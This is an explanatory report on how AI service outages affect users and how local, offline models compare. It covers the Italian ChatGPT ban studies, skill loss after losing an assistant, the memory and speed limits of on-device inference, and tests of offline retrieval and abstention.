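| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Two to four business days | No clear change in experienced developers' overall output; less experienced ones about 10% more likely to produce something |
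| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Four weeks of ban, four weeks after | Code contributions down 6.4%, and down 15.2% among novices |

The fall of around 50% reported in the 2023 paper's abstract refers to releases, meaning packaged versions of a program that other people can download. The abstract calls it a fall in Italian developers' "output", which is too broad. On an average day, only 2.4% of the developers with an organisation on their profile released anything, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for developers without an organisation. The effect was gone in the next three business days.

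In the 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky asked whether a developer had produced any output on a given day. Most of that output is commits, which are saved changes to code, and a developer can make many of them before releasing anything. The new paper also repeats the estimate for releases and confirms the earlier result, so the two papers conflict less than their headlines do. Italian developers seem to have kept writing code while putting off releases, which resembles what Wu found among trading programmers.

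Over four business days, experienced developers became about a fifth less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or an outstanding task). Kreitmeir and Raschky think these developers had been using ChatGPT mainly for debugging.

The apparent gain among less experienced developers, whom the paper defines by the age of their accounts, is harder to explain. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, or had distracted them. But most of the gain comes from a decline in the other countries, where the share of less experienced developers who produced something on a given day fell by 1.9 percentage points. In Italy, that share rose by only about 0.5 points.

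The days after the ban fell in the week before Easter, when many Spanish universities close. A holiday dip in Spanish activity would make Italy look better by comparison, even if nothing changed in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no sign of seasonal effects in two GitHub actions that people do not use ChatGPT for, but students' coding may follow the calendar more closely than those actions do.

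Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners. They counted new projects, commits and proposed code changes each week, and adjusted for the number of working days in each country. Novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, contributed 15.2% less during the ban, and their output had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended. More experienced groups showed no clear change. Developers in Italy also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though that result is statistically weak.

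Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short window of the 2024 paper, since software projects move in cycles of several weeks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week of the ban alone. The difference between counting contributions and recording only whether there were any doesn't explain it either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results with counts. The choice of comparison countries and the treatment of holidays are more likely causes, but nobody has tested this directly.

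Many Italians also got around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after it began. So did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The studies count these people as having lost access, so they probably understate the effect on those who did. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought in 2023 that time spent finding a workaround might explain the missing releases.

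Switching to another assistant was harder then than it is now. Bonabi and colleagues point out that Google's Bard, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude were not yet available in Italy. They leave out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model and was open to people who had joined a waiting list. They checked whether people had moved to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, by comparing projects in the programming languages it supported with projects in other languages. Contributions fell by similar amounts in both groups.

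The longer study, which gives the better estimate of the ban's effect, found a modest loss of output, mostly among newer developers. It covers a time when ChatGPT was four months old and programmers mainly copied code from a chat window. Developers who now leave whole tasks to an AI agent may lose more when it stops.

### Working without help

Some tasks can wait until the assistant is back and still turn out well. But some people have to carry on without it, and the quality of their work then depends on their own skills. There is evidence that using an assistant can strengthen those skills, and also evidence that it can weaken them.

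In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. A tool based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. With the tool, the workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

The tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours, and the researchers used those outages to check whether workers had learned from it. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's test overloaded the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. If workers had only been copying its suggestions, they should have slowed to their old pace during the outages.

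Workers who had used the tool for only a month slowed to roughly their old pace during outages. After three months of use, workers finished chats faster during outages than they had before getting the tool. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that people learned by trying the suggested wording and watching how customers responded.

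The outage estimates are noisy, and chats during outages may have differed from ordinary ones. The estimates also cover only how long chats took, because the researchers could not tell whether an individual chat had solved the customer's problem. Support workers also get the same questions repeatedly (two topics made up half of all chats), which makes good answers easier to remember.

In three experiments, people did worse after losing an assistant than people who had never had one. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States and randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-5 while they solved problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without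 warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Experiment | Solved: after using AI / never had AI | Skipped: after using AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could copy enough answers to stay in. For the second experiment, they screened everyone with a test beforehand and gave the comparison group a panel of worked examples, which they later removed, as they did the assistant. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been due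 to chance.

How well people did without the assistant seems to depend on how they had used it. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the assistant said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the start.

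The comparison group had also just practised on 11 fraction problems, while many people with the assistant had practised on few or none. The results may therefore reflect a lack of practice more than a loss of existing skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. People whose jobs depend on the result might give up less readily than volunteers paid a fixed fee.

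These findings are compatible with those from the call centre, where support workers spent months judging each suggestion and dealing with the customer's reply. Many participants in the experiments, by contrast, only copied an answer. Someone who uses an assistant as a source of examples may well keep the benefit during an outage, but someone who hands over the whole task has had little chance to learn it.

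For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to avoid language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study ended or dropped them. Others accepted lower standards, such as rougher English in emails to a professor. One junior programmer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Web searches felt slow, and several people were reluctant to bother colleagues with questions they would have asked a model.

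The participants found some advantages too. Several understood their work better or felt it was more their own, and two found other people more helpful than a model. But the participants had volunteered, knew about the interruption in advance and could quit. One said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due that week, so the study probably missed some of the worst difficulties. It also had no comparison group and did not measure the quality of anyone's work. The study can show which kinds of loss occur, but not how common they are. The same is true of *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a working paper that describes frustration, humour and anxiety among Reddit users during a ChatGPT outage in December 2024.

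### Software that calls a model

The programs already trading on Ethereum carried on as usual while their operators had trouble releasing new ones. Wu found that the number of arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between exchanges, was 0.99 of normal during outage hours, with an interval of 0.96 to 1.02. Ethereum adds a new batch of transactions every 12 seconds, and a competitive program must decide within milliseconds. A call to a cloud model takes several seconds, which is too slow for this trading, so the programs run without an assistant even if one helped write their code.

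Liquidations, in which a program repays part of a risky loan and takes the borrower's collateral at a discount, were a possible exception. They fell to between about a quarter and a half of normal, depending on which days Wu used for comparison. But liquidations happen mostly when prices move sharply, and in some comparisons they were already low before the outage began. Wu could not determine the cause of the drop.

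Software that sends every request to a cloud model has no such protection, so without a fallback it fails whenever the model does. For example, a shop's automated help desk that relied only on OpenAI's API would have failed for some or all of its customers during the disruption of July 23, 2026. None of these studies measures the losses from such failures, and Wu's results cannot provide an estimate because the trading programs did not call a model.

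When the call centre's tool failed, customers could still get an answer because a worker was already in the conversation. If the company had let the model reply by itself, the same fault would have left customers waiting. A deployer can find out which of its systems depend on the provider by blocking the provider's address on a test machine and seeing what stops working.

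## How a model runs on the user's own machine

A local assistant avoids every fault between the user and a data centre, but the user's machine has to do the computing instead. The limit is usually the machine's memory, whose size determines which models fit and whose speed largely determines how fast they answer.

### Loading the weights

When the user starts a local assistant, the inference engine copies the weights from the disk into memory. A simple rule gives the space they need:

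memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB, which is more memory than many laptops have free. Most people who run models at home therefore use a *quantised* version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a typical method divides the weights into small groups, stores a scale factor for each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 steps on that scale. The same model then takes 4 GB, and one with 70 billion parameters takes 35 GB.

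The rounding slightly changes the model's calculations and can make its answers worse. The loss in quality is usually modest at four bits and tends to grow quickly below that, but it varies with the model and the task. AI Engineer's *Local and On-Device AI*, a guide for software developers, advises choosing the precision by testing each version on examples of the intended work.

Model files are often larger than the rule predicts. At four bits, a model with 9 billion parameters should take 4.5 GB, but TWiT.tv's *How to Run AI Models Locally on Your Mac* (2026) describes a 6.6 GB download for the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Quantised files usually also contain the scale factors and store some sensitive weights at higher precision.

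A running model also needs more memory than its file takes up on disk. AI Engineer cites a test of FunctionGemma, a very small Google model that turns requests into commands for a phone. The file was 288 MB, but the program's memory use peaked at 551 MB on a Samsung S25 Ultra, with a prompt of only 512 tokens. The operating system and other apps need room too, so a laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot comfortably run a model that takes 15 GB.

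### Reading the prompt

The engine then runs the whole prompt through the model, including the earlier conversation and any instructions the app adds. Engineers call this phase prefill. The model can process many prompt tokens at once, so processor speed usually matters more here than memory speed.

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 32 trillion operations to process a 2,000-token prompt (about 1,500 words). A processor that sustains 8 trillion operations a second would take four seconds. The same machine would take at least 100 seconds to begin its answer if the prompt were a 50,000-token report.

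Many new laptops and phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic, but the software may not use it. AI Engineer explains that a chip may support only some of a model's operations. The engine then has to run the others on the main processor, and moving data between the two can take more time than the faster chip saves.

During prefill the engine also begins to fill the key-value cache. To predict the next token, the model compares the latest token with the earlier ones. The engine saves the numbers it needs for this comparison so that it does not have to recalculate them each time. For every token, each layer of the model stores "keys", which help to find relevant earlier tokens, and "values", which carry information from them. The cache grows with the conversation:

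cache, in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parts of a layer that make separate comparisons. A model with 8 billion parameters might have 32 layers and 8 key-value heads, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, so each token adds about 131,000 bytes to the cache. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 1 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens takes up 13 GB, more than three times as much as the quantised weights.

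Quantising the weights doesn't shrink this cache, so a model that loads easily can still run out of memory on a long document. Some models reduce the problem by limiting how much of the earlier text certain layers use. Engines can also store the cache at lower precision.

### Writing the answer

The engine then produces the answer one token at a time, a phase called decoding. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every weight takes part in every token, so the engine has to read all of them from memory each time. On most personal machines this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, which puts a ceiling on speed:

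maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. At 100 GB/s, the 4 GB model can produce at most 25 tokens a second, and the 35 GB model fewer than three. A 300-word answer of about 400 tokens would take at least 16 seconds from the smaller model and 140 seconds from the larger one.

The engine also has to read the cache for each token, so answers slow down as a conversation gets longer. In the example above, the maximum speed falls from 25 tokens a second to about 20 after 8,000 tokens of conversation, and to about six after 100,000.

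Actual speeds can fall well short of the ceiling. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured three generations of Alibaba's smallest Qwen model on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone. Each had about half a billion parameters and ran without quantisation, so its weights took roughly 1 GB. The newest, Qwen 2.5, produced 17 tokens a second. If the phone's memory delivered 50 GB/s, the ceiling would have been about 50 tokens a second. Qwen 1.5 was nominally the same size but reached 23 tokens a second, so a model's design also affects its speed. Phones also slow their processors as they heat up, which a short test may miss.

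Speculative decoding can generate text faster than the limit set by reading the large model's weights once for each token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft is right, one reading of the large model's weights yields several tokens.

A server in a data centre can process many customers' requests together, so each time it reads the model's weights, it produces a token for every request. A laptop serving one person produces only one token per reading, which is a large part of why the same model is often slower at home.

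### Mixture-of-experts models

Some models avoid reading all their weights for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into small networks called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them for each token. According to Raschka's notes on Inkling, a model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, most of its layers contain 256 experts. Each token uses six of these, plus two that are always active. Only 41 billion of the model's 975 billion parameters are active for any one token.

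The maximum speed therefore depends on the number of active parameters but, as with Mistral Large 4, the storage needed depends on the total number. The table applies the two formulas at four bits per weight and leaves out the cache.

| Model | Parameters (active, if fewer) | Memory for weights | Ceiling at 100 GB/s | Ceiling at 1,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7 billion | 1.9 GB | 54 tokens/s | 541 tokens/s |
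| Any dense 8B model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 25 | 250 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 7 | 74 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | 17.5 GB | 67 | 667 |
| Any dense 70B model | 70 billion | 35 GB | 3 | 29 |
| Inkling | 975 billion (41 billion) | 488 GB | 5 | 49 |

Qwen3.6 35B A3B takes 30% more memory than the dense Qwen3.8 27B, but its maximum speed for generating text is nine times as high. This makes it attractive for a laptop with plenty of fairly slow memory, though the dense model scores higher on tests.

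An engine can leave some experts on the disk and fetch them as needed, but disks are much slower than memory. If the engine had to read all 1.5 GB of active weights for each token from a disk at 5 GB/s, the maximum speed of Qwen3.6 35B A3B would drop from 67 tokens a second to about three.

### What current machines can run

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its test results into a score called the Progress Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The scores can therefore be used to rank models, but a model with twice the score is not twice as capable.

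Phones can hold models of up to about 4 billion parameters, roughly the size of the larger Gemini Nano. K2 Horizon 3.7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, ranks first among the open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* with 242 points, followed by MiniCPM5-2B with 221.

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate hardware tiers for computers. It matches models of about 9 to 21 billion parameters with a standard laptop or a graphics card with 8 to 16 GB of memory. Models of 24 to 35 billion parameters need a 24 GB graphics card or a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory.

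The highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* belong to that upper tier. Nanbeige4.3-33B scores 306 points and Qwen3.8 27B scores 303. K2 Horizon 7B, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop, scores 263, the same as Qwen3.8 27B when the larger model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

A third group of machines has 128 GB of memory. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) lists Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo desktops, and a new family of RTX Spark laptops, whose best versions all have that much. Apple has sold a MacBook Pro with 128 GB for years, so it can be used to compare older and newer models on the same amount of memory. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, the best open-weight model that fitted on this laptop scored 10 on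 Artificial Analysis' older Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026.

The model with 47 points was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and fitting it on the laptop required compressing many of its weights to about two bits each. Artificial Analysis generally tests models on hosted servers, so the score is probably for the full version, and the compressed copy may perform worse.

The largest open-weight models are too big for almost anyone to run on their own machine. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 1,200 GB at four bits per weight. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that few teams can run it themselves and calls the 27-billion-parameter version on a laptop "a fun consolation prize".

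### The cost of memory

Local assistants need a lot of memory, which is expensive. Ackerman warns that coming close to the best cloud models requires specialised hardware, or at least either plenty of memory or an even more expensive graphics card with its own fast memory.

High memory prices could limit local AI most for people with poor or expensive internet connections, who have the most to gain from a model that runs offline. Many of them buy cheap phones, and manufacturers have a reason to give those phones less memory to keep prices down, which would leave room only for a smaller model.

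For people with more money, the comparison depends on how much they would otherwise pay a provider. Epoch AI, a research group, put the price of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, at under $2,500 in August 2025. Ackerman says cloud subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month. At $2,500, the card costs about as much as ten years of the cheapest subscription or one year of the most expensive. This leaves out electricity and the rest of the computer, and the card's price may have changed since. The subscription also buys access to a better model.

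### How far local models trail the cloud

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of the lag. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its general capability index, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it estimated a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills.

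Those figures describe the best open models of any size, most of which need a server. For models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the delay was 6 to 12 months. It warned that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

Later results fit that estimate but also support the warning. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that two open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, had reached the general level of GPT-5, then eight months old. They matched or beat some versions of GPT-5 at tasks that use software tools. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, they scored −42 and −45, while the GPT-5 versions scored −10. A small model has fewer weights in which to store facts, and this matters more when it cannot look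 anything up.

The choice of tests can also make the gap look small or large. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported in August that Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. This matched GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cloud models, and was one point below open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The highest score Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured by September 1 was 66, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

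Artificial Analysis has since revised the index. Its *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the small model 20 points, while Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 at 50. The gap between the two models has grown from 14 points on the old index to 30 on the new one. Both scores fell, so the new tests are evidently harder. They include long office tasks and software work with many steps, where a small early error can spoil everything that follows, which may be why the small model lost more. Anthropic has released a newer model since then, so the gap to the best cloud assistant is probably even wider.

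The small model may also take far too long on a laptop to achieve its score. On hosted servers, Qwen3.8 27B took an average of 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens a second, or about 110,000 tokens. Most of this text is reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and most users never see it. At four bits per weight, a laptop with 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth can generate at most about seven tokens a second, so one task would take more than four hours. With reasoning switched off, it would take about an hour and 40 minutes, but the model's score falls from 20 to 10.

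Everyday questions need far fewer tokens than these tasks, so a laptop may be fast enough for a short summary or a translation.

### A test on research data

Nixon and colleagues, who study health and society, tested whether local models could prepare survey data for analysis, which involves combining answers from different years and recoding them consistently. The agreements that give researchers access to personal data often forbid sending it to an outside service, which can rule out cloud models for this work.

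The researchers gave eight open-weight models 20 tasks from a long-running study of young people in England. Each model worked as an agent that received instructions and a description of the data, wrote a program in the language R, ran it and corrected errors. Each model tried every task three times. The researchers compared the models' tables with ones that experienced colleagues had prepared. A column of categories, such as type of job, counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched.

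| Model | Parameters (active, if fewer) | Columns produced correctly | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 85.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion (3.6 billion) | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 24 billion | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | 73.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 62.1% | 53.3% |
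| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | 52.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion (4.5 billion) | None | None |

Larger models generally did better, but the 9-billion-parameter Qwen beat a Ministral model 50% larger. Gemma 4 E4B failed every time because it could not reliably format its commands as the agent software required. Nixon and colleagues do not attribute this to its coding ability, so it might do better with different software.

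The weaker models' mistakes were easy to miss. Ministral's programs ran without warnings and produced tables that looked normal. In one table, it had entered missing incomes as "1" instead of "−1". In the correct data, people who had been in paid work at 19 earned £38.64 less at 32 than the others. In Ministral's data they earned £10.60 more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Data from Gemma 4 31B gave the same results as the correct data in all six analyses the researchers checked.

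These results depended on detailed instructions. With brief ones, the best model got only 63.1% of the columns it produced right, though much of the decline came from different ways of coding missing answers. The study did not run the same test on a cloud model, so it cannot show how much accuracy a researcher loses by working locally. The hardware tiers are estimates for quantised versions, but the researchers used a university computing facility, so a quantised copy on a laptop might score lower.

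### Hidden connections

Even when a computer holds all of a model's weights, the assistant may not work offline, because the software around the model may need the internet. The weights also have to be downloaded first, and an app may install in seconds but fetch several gigabytes of weights only when the user first asks a question, as Chrome does with Gemini Nano. Someone who installs such an app before a flight and first opens it on board will have no model to use.

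Login can cause the same problem. An app may require an account even when inference is local, and it may check the account every time it starts or only when an earlier login expires. Paid software can also check its licence with a remote server. Such an app could work offline for days and then stop, although nothing on the computer has changed. Inference requires neither check. TWiT.tv's guide uses Ollama, a free program that needs no account and can run a downloaded model with Wi-Fi switched off.

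Ollama also offers cloud features, so its answers may come from a remote server instead of the user's machine. Other software may make small network requests in the background. AI Engineer notes that a program that downloads models may check for information about the files, send login details or report usage data. If the program handles a failed request badly, it may hang or refuse to load a model that is already on the disk.

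A local model keeps running when it can't reach web search or remote tools, such as an online calendar, a company database or a hosted service that reads scanned documents. Without them, the assistant may report an error, or it may answer from the model's weights alone, and the user may not notice the difference.

"Local" can also mean that the model runs on another machine in the same building. An office server can answer a request from a laptop without the internet, but the two still need a working office network. If the model runs inside a web browser, the browser usually has to download the page and the code that runs the model from a server, unless the browser has saved copies of both.

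The simplest way to find these dependencies is to disconnect the machine, restart it and complete an ordinary task, including opening files and using any tools. Asking one question in a window that is already open is a weak test, because the program may already have logged in and loaded everything it needs. The machine should stay offline for as long as the user expects to be without a connection, since a login or licence may expire only after several days.

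## How reliable the answers are offline, and what a local fallback adds

A local model can respond to every question and still be of little use. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's Raspberry Pi experiment, the smallest model returned some text for all 300 questions but correctly answered only 27 of the 100 that could be answered from its documents. For 90 of the 300 questions, it gave a citation but no answer.

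Availability alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful an offline assistant is. When a model runs on the user's machine, the assistant usually responds more often, but a smaller share of its answers are correct. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the connection is and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### What a disconnected model loses

Without a connection, a model has no information about events after its training. It also cannot look up older facts that it never learned or learned badly.

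In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026), Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues at the delivery company DoorDash tested five cloud models with and without the providers' own web search. Search raised average accuracy from 30.8% to 87.7% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 56.4% to 72.6% on FreshQA, which tests knowledge that changes over time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may store more facts, but a small local model probably stores fewer.

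Search also reduces the number of invented facts. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5 in 2025, covers seven models. Their error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, a test that checks individual claims in a longer text. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five of the seven, and their rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%.

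A connected system can also pass difficult questions to a larger model. *SWARM-LLM* (2026) proposes this for homes, factories and campuses. Each device runs a small model, which can query models on neighbouring devices or send complex and high-risk questions to a large model in the cloud. The large model also helps retrain the small ones on difficult questions. If the connection to the cloud fails, the devices can still compare answers, but their models may all lack the same fact.

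Cloud models make mistakes too, but their users get improvements automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the version of GPT-5.6 Sol added to ChatGPT in August made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on deliberately difficult prompts. A model saved on a disconnected laptop before then would not have improved.

### Storing documents on the device

A local document store can replace part of what search provides. Software splits the documents into short passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. The language model writes an answer based on those passages. This process, called *retrieval*, can run entirely offline.

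*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a system of this kind for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where connections are unreliable and mobile data is expensive. An Android app searches 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guidelines and related documents, then gives the three best matches to Gemma 4 E4B. The document store adds about 275 MB to the model's 3.66 GB. Each answer cites its sources, so a nurse can check the original wording.

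The store covers only the subjects someone chose for it. It goes out of date like the model does, but replacing a guideline is much easier than retraining a model. Retrieval also works only if the model uses the right passage and declines to answer when no passage answers the question. The Raspberry Pi experiment tested both abilities.

### The Raspberry Pi experiment

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis filled their document store with 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. The passages and questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension test. There were 100 questions of each of three kinds:

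- Answerable questions, with an answer in one of the stored passages.
- Unanswerable questions about topics in the store, which their writers had designed to look answerable.
- Questions about seven other articles that the researchers had left out of the store.

An ideal system would answer the first hundred and decline the other two hundred. Declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient is called *abstention*. The models were prompted to answer only from the passages and cite one by number or, if they couldn't, to reply "unanswerable". All three were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with weights stored at about four bits each, and ran with the network cut off.

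| Model and passages per question | Correct, lenient | Correct, strict | Median time | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 3 passages | 27% | 17% | 10 s | 77 J |
| 3 billion, 1 passage | 45% | 19% | 8 s | 62 J |
| 3 billion, 3 passages | 75% | 31% | 22 s | 174 J |
| 3 billion, 5 passages | 52% | 20% | 36 s | 286 J |
| 7 billion, 3 passages | 75% | 74% | 50 s | 399 J |

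The percentages refer to the 100 answerable questions. Under the lenient measure, a response is correct if it contains the reference answer. Under the strict one, it must also have few other words. The 3-billion model matched the 7-billion one on the lenient measure in less than half the time, but its median answer was 12 tokens long, compared with two for the 7-billion model. The tie is uncertain because there were so few questions. Each model got 16 right that the other got wrong, and the true difference could be about 12 points in either direction.

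Giving the model more passages did not always help. The software found the right passage among the top three for 98% of answerable questions, and retrieving five did not raise that share. But with five passages instead of three, the 3-billion model declined 31% of the answerable questions, up from 13%, and made more mistakes on those it did answer, probably because the extra passages distracted it. With only one passage, it was fast but declined too often (39%).

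With three or more passages, the models spent 89–95% of their running time reading the prompt. The board drew about 8 watts with every model, so slower answers used more energy. The 7-billion-parameter model used 399 joules per answer, or about 0.11 watt-hours, so a 50 watt-hour battery could in principle power about 450 answers. The power and energy figures come from the board's own sensors, not an external meter.

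### What each abstention check caught

The researchers started with each model's own decisions to decline and then added three checks. The table shows the 7-billion model with three passages.

| Checks in use | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Wrong, as a share of all answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | 75% | 71% | 36% |
| Plus a format check | 75% | 77% | 29% |
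| Plus a similarity threshold | 68% | 84% | 24% |
| Plus a support check | 61% | 87% | 24% |

On their own, all three models declined 91–99% of questions about missing articles. They did much worse when the store covered the topic but not the answer. The smallest model declined 47% of those questions and the 3-billion-parameter model declined 66%.

The format check is a simple rule that treats a citation with no answer as a refusal. It rejected no correct answers and needed almost no computing time. For the smallest model, it cut the share of wrong answers from 81% to 46%. Most of this improvement came from reclassifying the 90 empty responses, which would probably have fooled few users. The number of false statements stayed at 23.

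The similarity threshold stops the model from answering if even the closest passage is too unlike the question. The researchers set it so that about 90% of answerable questions would pass. On questions not used to set it, the threshold rejected 88% of those about missing articles but only 28% of the unanswerable ones on familiar topics. A passage can closely resemble a question without containing the answer. Adding the threshold to the models' other checks removed seven correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter model and eight from the 3-billion-parameter model.

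The support check used a second small model to test whether any passage implied the answer. This took more than two seconds per answer, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost another seven correct answers without any drop in its share of wrong ones. The software first had to turn each question and answer into a statement, and some of these statements were ungrammatical, so a better version of the check might work.

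Checking whether the answer's exact words appeared in the passages did not help either. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 23 unanswerable questions, and in 22 cases it had copied its answer word for word from a passage that did not answer the question. Some of these answers may still have been right, since nobody checked whether another of the 950 passages contained the answer. None of the checks can detect false statements in the documents themselves, as the researchers found when they planted some in a separate test of signed updates.

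The experiment used one device, one model family and one set of English questions. People wrote those questions while looking at the passages, which probably makes the right passage easier to find than for a real user's question. The questions about missing articles came from only seven articles, so the good result on them may not hold for other subjects. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models of the same size may do better.

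Both researchers disclose in the paper that they work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this field. They used open-source software and published their code and data, so others can repeat the tests.

### Where stored documents help less

Another test of the same 7-billion-parameter model gave a much worse result. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) first asked the model questions without any documents to find out which it could already answer. Pandey then asked them again with a passage containing the text of the correct answer. The model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously failed, and it failed 41.6% of those it had previously answered correctly.

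The first number, 14.6%, probably understates the model's ability. Pandey's store held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 75.6% of the questions had a "matching" passage. Many of these passages may have mentioned the right name or year in an unrelated context, which would have given the model little help. Pandey also required an exact match with the reference answer, and a more generous count raises the figure to about 21%. The second number is more worrying, because real searches often return unrelated passages. Every model Pandey tested, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, did better without ordinary search results than with them.

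Ren found a milder version of the same problem in the medical app. On 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya, the model's answers included 32.8% of the key facts without retrieved passages and 27.9% with them. A better search method found more relevant passages but barely improved the answers. Ren kept retrieval anyway because it lets a nurse trace the advice to a guideline.

Small differences in wording could change what the app found. When asked about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the app found a passage naming suitable drugs and named them in its answer. When the question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the app found a definition and a student exercise, and its answer mentioned only "an antiemetic".

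A similarity threshold did not help here. When Ren compared relevant and irrelevant passages for the Kenyan cases, the relevant one had the higher similarity score 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the corresponding figure for telling answerable from unanswerable questions on familiar topics was 68%. Users of a specialised assistant are likely to ask mostly about its subject, so these figures are a better guide to real use than the nearly perfect results for missing articles.

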